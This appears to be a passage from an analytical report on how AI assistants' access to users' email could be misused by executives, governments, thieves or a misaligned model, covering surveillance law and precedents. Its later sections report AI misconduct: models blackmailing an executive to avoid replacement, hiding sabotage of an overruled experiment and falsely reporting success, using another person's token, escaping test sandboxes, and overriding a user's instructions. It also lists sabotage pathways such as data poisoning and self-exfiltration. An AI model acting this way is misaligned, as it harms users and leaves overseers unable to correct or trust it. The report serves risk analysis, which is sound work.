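**Unseen use.** This premise has the best support. Reading a mailbox removes nothing from it, and Alzabarah looked people up for six months. A chief executive could also lie about the reason for the search, as the one in the scenario does. His main risk is inside the company, where logs record what the software does and colleagues may wonder why. A search of a few thousand chosen mailboxes could probably stay secret for months. Searching everyone's mail would use far more computing power, which someone in the company would have to approve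 or overlook.

An insider could gain leverage over the people who matter without access to millions of accounts. There might be ten directors who could dismiss a chief executive, and perhaps fifty officials investigating his company. Using their mail to blackmail them would be crude and would risk exposure. Learning what the investigators have found or how the directors intend to vote may be more useful, and an insider could do that without their knowledge.

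In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar imagines AI making an intensive, personal effort to win over each member of Congress, though she says nobody knows how well this would work. Access to members' mail would presumably help by showing what each of them wanted or feared.

However, the holder can see only the accounts that somebody has connected to an assistant. Many officials work on government systems that may not allow outside assistants, so he might have to rely on their private accounts or on the accounts of people who write to them. Even if he learned exactly what a determined opponent was planning, he might be unable to prevent it.

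**Leverage after discovery.** Blackmail becomes much less effective once the public knows what happened. The victims have a reason to come forward together, and every secret the blackmailer publishes is further evidence against him. The company can withdraw a disloyal model, although Forethought warns that the model may already have passed its loyalty to its successors.

A holder could still keep whatever he had gained before anyone found out, such as a law passed by Congress, an approved merger or an ally in office. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the government takes away the chief executive's special access within months, but this makes little difference because the models are already loyal to him. Someone who had only read people's mail would have no loyal models to replace his access, so he would have to turn what he learned into something lasting while it was still secret.

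**No way to undo it.** This is the weakest premise. Google could refuse the company's tokens, users could revoke them, and prosecutors could charge the people responsible. An AI company has no police or army to resist with. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 and notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough. But those battalions had weapons, and coup attempts are rare in mature democracies.

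The published scenarios deal with this problem by giving one company an enormous lead. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, observes that the top companies have been within a few months of each other in capabilities. If AI greatly sped up AI research, a lead of a few months could become vast, and the police and the military might come to depend on one company's systems.

A company that far ahead would hardly need its users' mailboxes, and one without that lead would probably face rivals, courts and hosts that could stop it, so account access alone is unlikely to bring lasting power. But it could help someone who already had another route to power and needed to win a close vote, learn of an investigation early or find out which officials would resist.

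### Mail and phone companies have had access for decades

Google has been technically able to read its users' Gmail for over twenty years, and phone companies could listen to calls long before that. None is known to have used this access to seize power in a country. Something must have restrained them, presumably the law, their own employees and the fear of losing customers, and all of these restrain AI companies too.

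The record is reassuring but short. Suppose that ten large companies have each had such access for twenty years, which makes 200 company-years without a known attempt. This is compatible at the 95% level with a yearly risk of up to about 1.5% per company. At that upper limit, the chance of at least one attempt across five companies over the next ten years would be 53%. The true risk may be a tiny fraction of this, but 200 company-years are too few to establish that.

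AI has now made it possible to read everyone's mail without a large staff. This makes Google more dangerous too, so the concern is not limited to newer companies. Unlike a mail service, though, AI assistants also advise the people whose mail they can read. Of the restraints on company leaders, AI most directly weakens the one that employees provide.

### How much subtle manipulation can achieve

One commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario doubted that slight sabotage of opponents and slightly favourable media coverage could make anyone a dictator. The commenter guessed that such methods would multiply the odds by at most ten. If a chief executive's odds were otherwise 1 in 10,000, they would rise to about 1 in 1,000, a serious increase that still makes success very unlikely. Many people compete for power, and it is hard to shift the balance far without the losers noticing. The commenter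 thought that even TikTok, despite its influence on what people watch, had never been able to put a much more pro-Chinese candidate in power.

The scenario's author replied that the AI would know what everyone involved wanted and could coordinate its influence on all of them, and that a chief executive starts with unusual prestige. The commenter then agreed that manipulation might well succeed if the AI were far better at politics than any human, but doubted that a weaker AI could succeed.

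Account access somewhat strengthens the author's reply, since people's mail is an excellent guide to what they want. The experimental evidence so far favours the commenter, since covert argument barely moved opinion in the study by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla. But that chatbot couldn't read anyone's mail, and it had far less political skill than the scenario assumes.

### Stronger levers

An AI company's leaders may have better ways to gain power than reading users' mail. Hadshar writes that they could use AI to seize control of existing institutions, become so rich that institutions no longer constrain them, or damage other people's ability to understand what is happening and organise against it. Connected accounts might help with any of these, but none depends on them. Hadshar also says power may stay distributed, because AI may turn out less capable than she fears, competition may continue,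 and the people who hold power today will try hard to keep it.

AI companies, even one in third place, already have access to users' mailboxes, and it takes little effort to use. This access would probably be a minor part of a company's power if the company became as dominant as these writers imagine. Forethought suggests that many people would try to seize power only if they happened upon an easy opportunity. A chief executive who would never plan a coup might still be tempted to read the mail of directors who were about to dismiss him.

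## States that compel, steal or take over the access

Unlike an AI company, a government has police and an army. It can gain access to connected accounts by ordering the provider to help, stealing the credentials, or taking control of the company. AI companies already receive legal orders regularly, nearly all of them about a few people at a time. Hackers linked to China have stolen a Microsoft key that could open far more mailboxes than any assistant's stored access tokens. No government is known to have taken over an AI company to use its customers' accounts.

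### What an order can demand

Suppose investigators suspect one of Ruth's clients of fraud. They might order OpenAI to hand over what it already stores, such as Ruth's conversations with ChatGPT and the emails quoted in them. They might also order it to keep using her token for a month and pass on every new message from the client, or to have ChatGPT write to the client in her name and ask where the money went.

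American law deals most clearly with stored data. Police can get its content with a search warrant if they show a judge probable cause. The CLOUD Act of 2018 extends this to data on servers abroad, if the data is in the provider's "possession, custody, or control". OpenAI doesn't store all of Ruth's mailbox, but it has a token that could fetch it. Whether having the token counts as control of the mailbox seems to be an open question.

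The CLOUD Act also allows agreements under which foreign governments send orders directly to American companies. Britain's agreement took effect in October 2022. Two years later, the US Justice Department told Congress that Britain had sent more than 20,000 orders, nearly all to intercept communications as they happened. Britain may not use the agreement to target Americans.

American police need a wiretap order to keep collecting someone's communications in a criminal case, and the order expires after at most 30 days unless a judge renews it. Intelligence agencies have had a broader power under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets them direct American providers to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. A special court approves the categories and procedures once a year. According to *The restoration of FISA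 Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the program had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. The agencies also collect what Americans write to those targets.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection under it continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing directives remain binding until they expire, and that a provider that disobeys can still face contempt of court. The surveillance court reportedly gave its last yearly approval in March, so the agencies can probably continue collecting until 17 March 2027. After that, without a new law, they would generally need a separate order for each target. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) describes a push by senior Democrats to renew the power before then. Two Republican committee chairs had already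 urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

Congress widened the range of companies that Section 702 covers in 2024, and the wider definition probably includes the providers of AI assistants.

### The car that could listen

The closest precedent for making an AI company collect data involves cars. Around 2001, some luxury cars had a microphone and a phone link to a call centre. If a car was stolen, the company running the service could open the line and listen without the people inside knowing. The FBI realised it could listen to suspects the same way, and a federal court in Nevada ordered the company to help for 30 days at a time. The company obeyed the first order, resisted the next and eventually appealed. The court did not name the company, but The Register (2003) found that court records pointed strongly to ATX Technologies, which ran the system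 in Mercedes cars.

In the Ninth Circuit's *In the Matter of the Application of the United States* (2003), all three judges agreed that the wiretap law covered the company. It provided a communication service, even though another firm ran the phone network. It was also an "other person" whom the law obliges to help, a term the court read to mean anyone who provides a service to the target and is uniquely placed to assist. The company objected that its staff should not have to do the work, but the judges said the staff could be required to, because the FBI could not listen without them.

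The company still won, two votes to one. While the FBI listened, the driver could not use the service, and the emergency button would have sent only a tone, over a line that perhaps nobody but the FBI was monitoring. The law requires "a minimum of interference" with the customer's service, and the majority held that shutting it down completely exceeded that. Judge Tallman, dissenting, took the phrase to mean the least interference possible in the circumstances. He added that nobody had tried to use the service during the surveillance.

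Stanford CIS's *Auto communications systems permit secret eavesdropping* (2003) relayed the New York Times' view that the decision left ample room for such wiretaps. That view seems right for AI assistants. ChatGPT could copy Ruth's new mail to the FBI while still finding her invoices, so the car company's successful argument, that the wiretap disrupted its service, would probably fail.

OpenAI could also argue that the law requires only "necessary" assistance, and that its help isn't necessary because the FBI could get Gmail messages from Google. The court gave a similar argument little weight, noting that the phone company might have been able to help but that the car company could do it much more simply. OpenAI could then cite the court's observation that the law did not require the car company to redesign its system to make surveillance possible. That would help a provider that had made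 itself unable to use its customers' accounts without them, but most assistants need no redesign, because their tokens already work while the user is away.

The decision binds federal trial courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. But it concerns listening, and does not support an order to send messages as someone else.

### Yahoo in 2015

An order aimed at one target can involve searching everyone's mail. Reuters reported in October 2016 that Yahoo had secretly built software in 2015 to scan all incoming email in its customers' hundreds of millions of accounts on behalf of US intelligence. The New York Times reported that a surveillance court had ordered the search, and that Yahoo had adapted its filters for spam and child abuse images to look for a digital signature linked to a foreign terrorist organisation. Both accounts relied on unnamed sources. Yahoo called the Reuters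 article misleading and said the scanning it described did not exist on Yahoo's systems.

According to Reuters, Yahoo's executives had left the security team out of the decision. The team found the software within weeks, at first thought hackers had installed it, and then learned that the chief executive had approved it. The head of security, Alex Stamos, then resigned. This suggests that a few executives can carry out a secret order affecting every customer, but also that competent colleagues may notice.

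Yahoo's filter reportedly looked for a fixed signature, but a language model could search by meaning, for example for any message from someone planning to attend a protest. Assistants that check each new email for their users already do the reading this would require, so a government would only need to add a question for them to answer about each email.

### Britain's demand to Apple, and Chinese law

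Apple offers an iCloud setting called Advanced Data Protection, which keeps the encryption keys on users' devices so that Apple cannot read their files. In early 2025 the British government secretly gave Apple a technical capability notice, an order to maintain the ability to help with investigations. The authorities still need a separate warrant to read any data. Apple withdrew the setting from British users.

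*Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain later limited its demand to users in the UK, and that Apple went back to court. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. Officials had refused to acknowledge the notice for almost two years, according to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026). The tribunal has not yet considered whether the notice is lawful. The parties are aiming for a hearing in the first half of 2027, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

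Britain might use a notice to stop an AI provider from giving up its ability to use customers' tokens. It would not need a notice to create that ability, because most providers already have it.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and its Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when the police or security agencies collect data. Some scholars of Chinese law think foreign officials read the 2017 law too broadly, because it also requires the agencies to act lawfully. The wording probably matters less than whether a company could successfully refuse a demand. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, and no Chinese AI company is known to have publicly challenged such a demand.

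### Orders to act in an account

American law has no obvious provision for making an AI assistant send messages, delete data or make payments. Prosecutors might try the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders that help carry out other court orders. In 1977 the Supreme Court used it to make a phone company help record the numbers a suspect dialled, but stressed that the burden on the company was small. In 2016 the FBI used the Act to demand that Apple write software to help unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone. Apple refused, the FBI found another way in, and no appeals court ruled on whether the Act allowed such a demand.

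Australia has gone further. In 2021 it created warrants that let its federal police take over a suspect's online account, and others that let them alter or delete data to disrupt a crime. Each warrant concerns a particular investigation and needs approval from a judge or tribunal member. But the law shows that a legislature can come to treat acting in someone's account as ordinary police work. No government is publicly known to have ordered an AI company to make its assistant act in a user's accounts.

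### The companies' own figures

AI companies receive few requests, but the number is growing quickly. The figures for early 2026 come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, and the others come from earlier OpenAI and Anthropic reports. "Content" means what users typed, uploaded or received in reply, and "non-content" means details such as names and payment records.

| Company and period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
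|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

Government requests to OpenAI for user content rose elevenfold in eighteen months. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data from 84 accounts in response to 62 of 75 such requests. That is about one account for every 13 million monthly ChatGPT users, so the requests look like ordinary police work rather than mass access.

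The figures for secret national security orders are much less informative, because American law allows companies to publish them only in broad ranges. For the second half of 2025, OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 demands, affecting between 0 and 249 accounts. Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 of each for all of 2024. An order like the one Yahoo reportedly received might count as a single demand, and the number of accounts "affected" could depend on whether the company counted every mailbox it searched or only those with a match. None of these reports gives separate figures for data from connected accounts and the rest of users' conversations.

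### The case for lawful access

Some people use assistants to plan crimes, and a provider that could never help the police would protect those criminals along with everyone else. Intelligence officials say they also need continuing collection. NPR's *A key US spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026) cites the government's claim that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702. According to Defense One (2026), officials also argue that requiring a warrant to search the collected data for Americans would slow their work while threats from China and Iran are growing. The 60% figure is evidence that the information is useful, but not that officials would lose much of it under a warrant requirement.

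Defenders of Section 702 can point to real safeguards. The surveillance court must approve the rules for choosing targets and for searching what the agencies collect. The FBI's searches for Americans' communications fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. More than 25 civil society groups want Congress to add a warrant requirement, but *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* points out that this would not protect foreigners.

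These arguments are persuasive in cases involving individual suspects in a country with independent courts. They are weaker against a government that is trying to stay in power illegally, because it would probably replace the officials who apply the safeguards. Companies would then receive orders that looked valid. OpenAI (2026) promises to disclose data only in emergencies or in response to valid legal process that is consistent with international human rights norms. This would give the company grounds to refuse, but refusing would take courage if the government could arrest its executives.

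### The stolen Microsoft key

A state that cannot order a foreign provider to help can try to steal the access. In 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which the US government links to China, obtained one of the keys Microsoft used to sign tokens. An online service accepts a token with a valid signature, so someone with the signing key can make one for almost any account. Microsoft meant this key for consumer accounts, but a flaw in its software let the group use it to enter company and government mailboxes too.

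The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, investigated the case and reported in 2024. The group had read mail from 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had issued the key in 2016 and should have retired it years before the intrusion. When the Board reported, Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key.

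The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the theft. Its analysts had written their own alert using detailed logs, which Microsoft at the time sold only with a more expensive licence. Victims without those logs had little chance of noticing the theft.

According to the Board, the key could have opened essentially any mailbox in Microsoft's business email service, anywhere in the world. The group chose about 500, presumably because it wanted to stay hidden and had limited time to read what it took. Language models can now do much of that reading, but downloading everyone's mail would still attract attention.

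An assistant's token store would give a thief less power, because the tokens are encrypted and each opens only one user's account, within the token's scope. But a state can wait inside a company's systems for years, which criminals usually can't, and it may never use what it learns in a way that victims would notice.

Systems built for lawful access also attract thieves. In 2024 hackers linked to China broke into several American phone companies and reportedly reached the equipment those companies used for court-ordered wiretaps. If an AI company built a tool that let the police collect email from any connected account, the tool would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services.

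### Control of the company itself

A government that controlled an AI company could instruct its engineers directly. These orders would not appear in a transparency report, and the company's management would not challenge them in court. The government could also steer the assistant's behavior, which an order for data does not allow.

Governments have taken smaller steps in this direction. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models. Anthropic turned the models off for every customer to ensure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026) cites an Axios report for that deadline. The government lifted the restriction at the end of the month, and Anthropic began restoring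 access on 1 July. Bernama's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the release of its new models at the government's request two weeks after the order to Anthropic.

These measures restricted who could use a model and gave the government no access to anyone's account. But they show how quickly a leading company will change its service for all its customers when a government insists. Obeying an order to search everyone's mail would be a much harder decision, and more employees would probably resist.

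Russia offers a closer example, which suggests that a government can get around an executive's refusal by having someone more compliant take over. Pavel Durov, the founder of the social network VKontakte, said that the Russian security service had demanded the personal data of people who organised Ukrainian protest groups on the site in 2013, and that he refused. By April 2014 he had sold his shares, lost his job as chief executive and left the country, and businessmen close to the Kremlin controlled the company.

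*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) mentions in a footnote that AI companies may merge with government projects or come under partial state control. This would weaken one of the main checks on a company's leaders, which is that the services hosting user accounts can refuse the company's tokens. Google can refuse OpenAI's tokens, for example, but a government that controlled OpenAI might be able to order Google to keep accepting them. Hosts in other countries could still refuse.

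### Could the state simply ask Google?

American investigators who want Ruth's email gain almost nothing by going to OpenAI, because Google is subject to the same courts and has her whole mailbox, as well as records of where she signed in. Her bank has a fuller record of her payments than ChatGPT does. For a single suspect, then, investigators mainly gain her conversations with the assistant, which may reveal plans she never put in an email.

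Access to many services through one company saves investigators some paperwork in a single case. It matters more in a secret operation against a great many people, because fewer people have to know about the operation. Suppose an illegal search would need five employees at each of four hosts. If each of those 20 people has a 5% yearly risk of leaking, as before, the secret has a 36% chance of lasting a year. If five employees of one AI company could do the whole search, the chance would be 77%.

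Other companies can already act on people's accounts, so an assistant's ability to do so adds less than it seems to. Google could technically send mail as one of its users, and a bank can freeze a customer's money. But Google would have to build an unusual system to write convincing messages from millions of people, whereas an assistant writes in its users' names every day.

Connecting an assistant to an account makes the biggest difference to state access when the assistant's provider and the account's host are under different legal systems. If a German keeps her mail with a German company and connects it to ChatGPT, the US government can also approach OpenAI, a US company, for her mail. Connecting an assistant also makes a large difference when the host cannot decrypt the user's messages. Such a host cannot hand over their contents, but if the user lets an assistant read them, the assistant's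 provider may receive the text.

In most countries, the companies that host people's email are foreign. An authoritarian government that wants to read a dissident's Gmail has to persuade Google or the American authorities to help, and they may well refuse. If the dissident has connected the mailbox to an assistant from a domestic company, the government can order that company to fetch the mail with the access token the company already holds. Google could block the company's access, but it would first have to notice that the requests no longer served the user.

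## A misaligned model that already has the access

Executives, thieves and governments have to gain control of an assistant's access before they can misuse it, but the model inside the assistant already uses that access every day. When Ruth asks ChatGPT to find an invoice, the model chooses which emails to open and what to write, and OpenAI's software carries out its requests using her token. If the model had an aim of its own, Google would still see the usual software using a valid token, with no break-in to discover or stolen credential to cancel.

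A misaligned model pursues aims its developer and users did not intend. Unlike a secret loyalty, such an aim can arise without anyone planting it.

In most respects, though, the model is worse placed than a thief who has copied the token store. It never receives Ruth's token, and it can act in her account only during a task. A provider runs many separate copies of a model at once, all from the same weights, and each normally handles one user's task. Although the company can reach all the accounts, the copy that reads Ruth's invoices has no access to anyone else's mailbox or to what the other copies are doing. When the task ends, the copy stops running, and only what it saved in a memory or a file remains.

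### What a campaign would require

A model could use people's accounts in a harmful campaign only if four conditions held:

- It has an unintended aim that gives it a reason to misuse accounts.
- Many of the running copies have the same aim.
- Copies that serve different users act together.
- They achieve something important before someone stops them.

The four conditions depend on each other, so multiplying their separate probabilities would make the danger look too small. An aim that came from training would be in every copy from the start, and copies with the same aim might act alike without communicating. If each condition had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be 1 in 10,000. If the aim had a 10% chance and each of the other conditions then had a 50% chance, it would be 1 in 80. Both sets of numbers are invented, but the gap between them shows how much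 the danger depends on whether a model has such an aim at all.

### The blackmail experiment of 2025

The best-known evidence that a model might act against the people it works for is an experiment in which Anthropic tested 16 leading models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Each model played "Alex", an agent that monitored a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval.

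In the main version, Alex's instructions were to serve American interests. The emails showed that the company was moving away from that goal and that a new executive, Kyle, would replace Alex later that day with a system that shared the company's new aims. They also showed that Kyle was having an affair.

Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times with each model. Nine models blackmailed Kyle in at least 79% of their runs, three in 51% to 67%, and four in 15% or fewer. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rate, 96%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed him with the standard prompt, but a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12%. Anthropic calls this behavior agentic misalignment, meaning a model independently and intentionally chooses a harmful action.

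The researchers had deliberately closed off the more ethical options. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the rest of the board were out of reach, and that anyone who replaced Kyle would agree with him. Models generally preferred ethical means when they had them. None misbehaved when the scenario contained neither a threat to the model nor a conflict over goals, but either one was enough to cause misbehaviour. Models often misbehaved even when directly instructed not to.

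The models read a mailbox, recognised a secret as useful and exploited it using their permission to send email, as a human blackmailer with the same access would. But this was one mailbox and one victim, and the scenario supplied the motive. An assistant sorting Ruth's invoices has not been instructed to promote a cause or told by email that she will replace it at five o'clock. Anthropic knew of no such blackmail in real use at the time.

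### What later models did

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. They looked for other failures by placing newer models in simulated jobs.

In one simulation, each model played a research agent at an AI company. It had objected to an experiment, and the project's leader had overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. In one of those 11, it made the experiment ineffective, reported success, and admitted what it had done only when the leader asked directly. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, hid an unauthorised action in 1 of 20 runs. The other ten models hid nothing in 200 runs, although each openly blocked or changed the experiment in 2 to 13 of its 20 runs.

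These rates aren't a ranking of the models, because the researchers had adjusted the scenario until some of them failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test.

Another simulation is closer to Ruth's situation. The agent worked on the laptop of a startup founder who was closing his company and hiding a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped him and removed the payment from a spreadsheet. In another, it recognised the deception, sent facts from his files to the lawyer handling the closure, and later warned investors, even though he had told it to stop.

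In the second response, the assistant used a person's files and accounts against his instructions because it had judged him to be in the wrong. Many people would sympathise with this, but whether it is welcome depends entirely on the assistant's judgement. An assistant that did this across millions of accounts would exercise considerable power even if it usually judged well.

### Incidents outside simulations

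Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, disclosed misbehaviour in real work. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, the report found that the model had sometimes sent emails without authorisation and had aggressively acquired authentication tokens during internal pilot use. In one such case, described in Anthropic's system card for the model, it needed to do something on GitHub but was not logged in, so it found another user's token on an internal system and used it, knowing it was someone else's.

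The GitHub case is the closest known precedent for a model misusing people's credentials. It happened inside Anthropic, and the model used the token to finish its assigned task. If the same thing had happened in a company's token store, the model would have gone beyond directing its own work and held access to other people's accounts.

More serious incidents followed in cybersecurity tests. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. An outside partner had designed the tests as simulations without internet access but connected them by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no others as serious.

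Anthropic was most worried by the behaviour of Claude Mythos 5, a powerful model available to selected partners. The model made extensive efforts to upload a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation. When researchers changed the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions.

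The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a separate incident with Mythos 5, in which the testers had deliberately switched on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

OpenAI's agents also got out of a test environment. They exploited a previously unknown flaw and broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agent responsible also accessed four other public services. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October. One of its agents had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown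 after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

None of these incidents is known to have involved accounts that users had connected to ChatGPT or Claude. Most occurred in tests or in the companies' own work, where agents often have broad permissions and sometimes run without the usual safeguards. Lynch and colleagues describe an exception, in which an agent running on OpenClaw published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, to pressure him into accepting it.

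A model that escaped its limits inside a provider could presumably do more damage than one confined to a user's mailbox. Members of Congress asked Anthropic which internal systems a compromised model could reach, but Rep. Casar's office complained in a follow-up letter that the company did not fully answer. Meanwhile, Anthropic has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain customer data or model weights. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this reduction but gives no figures.

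### What kind of aim was it?

The models in the cybersecurity tests seem to have been trying to complete their tasks. Anthropic attributes its own incidents partly to poor security and partly to the models, which were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow goal and interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation.

Training may encourage the second fault. Models earn rewards for completing tasks, and a badly designed task can reward cheating. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks of this kind. In later cybersecurity simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. No publicly available model that Anthropic tested in the same simulations behaved as badly. But the company had frozen changes to its training tasks that spring, checked them and found problems in more than 10%.

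An assistant that puts too much weight on finishing its task might email Ruth's clients without permission to get an invoice paid, but that flaw would not obviously lead it to gather power over millions of people. That would take something more like a lasting, ambitious aim, and there is no documented case of a widely used assistant with one. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic held in February that models trained by its standard methods were relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent aims of this sort.

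Evidence about whether a model is misaligned is hard to check. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests.

### Would many copies share it?

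Copies of a model can behave differently even though they share the same weights. In the same scenario, GPT-5.5 helped the dishonest founder in one run and exposed him in another. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about a fifth of the British runs.

Rare misbehaviour can still add up to many incidents. Anthropic's first review found 3 incidents in 141,006 runs, or 1 in 47,000. If assistants carried out 100 million tasks a day in people's accounts and misbehaved at that rate, they would cause about 2,100 incidents a day. This is only an illustration, because the rate comes from hacking tests, which differ greatly from ordinary work. Even so many incidents would not amount to a campaign if each copy of the model was trying to finish a different user's task.

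A model could also acquire an aim after training, and the aim might then spread. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that this is the most plausible way in which a model might soon become consistently hostile. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model may be well behaved in nearly every situation but adopt a dangerous aim in a few, such as when someone gives it an unusually ambitious real task.
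2. Tests before release may never include those situations, so the model can pass them without hiding anything.
3. A copy with an ambitious long-term aim has a reason to pass it on, because more copies working towards the aim make success more likely.
4. Copies can influence one another through text that they share, for example in code that many of them work on or in public posts.

Redwood gives the real example of Grok, which for a time in 2025 often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. The trait spread through what the model read online, apparently without any plan. It was so obvious that people noticed quickly.

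How far an aim spreads depends on R, the average number of other copies that each affected copy passes it to. If R is below 1, the aim stops spreading after reaching an average of 1/(1 − R) copies, including the first, which is 2 copies if R is 0.5 and 10 if R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the number of affected copies can keep growing until something stops it. Nobody has measured R for an AI assistant, but it is presumably very low for serious aims, since most copies exist only briefly and few read what another has written.

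This calculation also helps explain why a past without large outbreaks isn't very reassuring. A model with an R of 0.9 would cause only small, scattered outbreaks, but a somewhat more capable successor with an R of 1.1 could cause a large one. Redwood Research similarly argues, without using the formula, that a lack of earlier failures is weak evidence when capabilities are rising.

Redwood nevertheless considers such spread "still quite unlikely right now" because current models are too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning. It expects these obstacles to weaken soon. It also found that recent safety documents from Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI and Meta did not discuss this risk. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update for the model Claude Mythos Preview did. Redwood largely agreed with that analysis but complained that Anthropic's overall assessment did not use it.

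Redwood is mainly concerned with agents that share code and systems inside AI companies. Consumer assistants share much less, because Ruth's assistant doesn't read other users' conversations. Email partly removes that separation, since text passes from one copy to another when Ruth's assistant writes to a client and the client's assistant reads the message. Most such text is routine, such as messages about invoices, and nobody has shown an aim spreading this way. Still, every newly connected mailbox adds to the amount of text passing between assistants.

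### Acting together across different users' accounts

AI agents can coordinate when they share an environment. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) describe groups of agents at OpenAI that worked together over the summer to cheat on tasks and gain internet access. They report that the agents debated, pressured one another and chose leaders. All three are campaigners who believe that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, and words such as "civilizations", which they take from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, may exaggerate the events. But the coordination removes one reason to think that separate copies would never act as a group.

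Copies that serve different users have fewer ways to communicate, because providers try to keep users' data separate for privacy. The ChatGPT flaw that Check Point found showed that this separation is imperfect, although people, rather than copies of the model, passed the messages in that demonstration.

Some harmful acts don't need coordination. The table shows what separate copies with the same aim could achieve without communicating, for each of the six kinds of act that a holder could carry out. The entries are inferences from how assistants work.

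| Act | What separate copies could achieve |
|---|---|
| Reading | Little, because what one copy learns normally stays in that user's conversation |
| Influencing | The same slant in every conversation |
| Writing in users' names | Many messages, though not a planned sequence |
| Moving money | Scattered thefts, where users have allowed payments |
| Deleting or locking out | Damage in many accounts, probably at different times |
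| Reaching further accounts | A few more accounts for each user, with no common use for them |

Reading users' accounts is among the least useful things a misaligned model could do with its access, though it is perhaps the most useful for a human with the same access. A copy of the model that finds a judge's secret may be unable to tell any other copy, and it may finish its task before it has a chance to use the secret.

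Influencing users is the misuse best suited to copies acting separately, because a model with a slight bias toward one political party could show it wherever it is used, without any plan. The effect would probably be small, since even a chatbot explicitly instructed to argue covertly barely changed opinions in the experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla.

### How far could it get before someone stopped it?

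Misaligned copies that don't communicate would also find it hard to wait until everything is ready, as human conspirators can, because no copy knows whether another has just alarmed its user. One clumsy attempt can expose the aim they all share. The provider can then switch the model off for everyone, which no government can do to a foreign spy service. A large visible act would therefore have to succeed within hours, as it would for any other holder of this access.

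The success of a slow, quiet campaign would depend on whether anyone was watching the model's work in users' accounts. The companies' published assessments contain much less information about this monitoring than about monitoring in their own offices.

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the danger that a model will tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. It rated this risk "very low but not negligible" and examined eight pathways:

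- making too little effort on safety research, across the board
- undermining particular pieces of safety research
- hiding flaws in code to help future misaligned models
- poisoning the data used to train future models
- copying itself to outside computers and operating there alone
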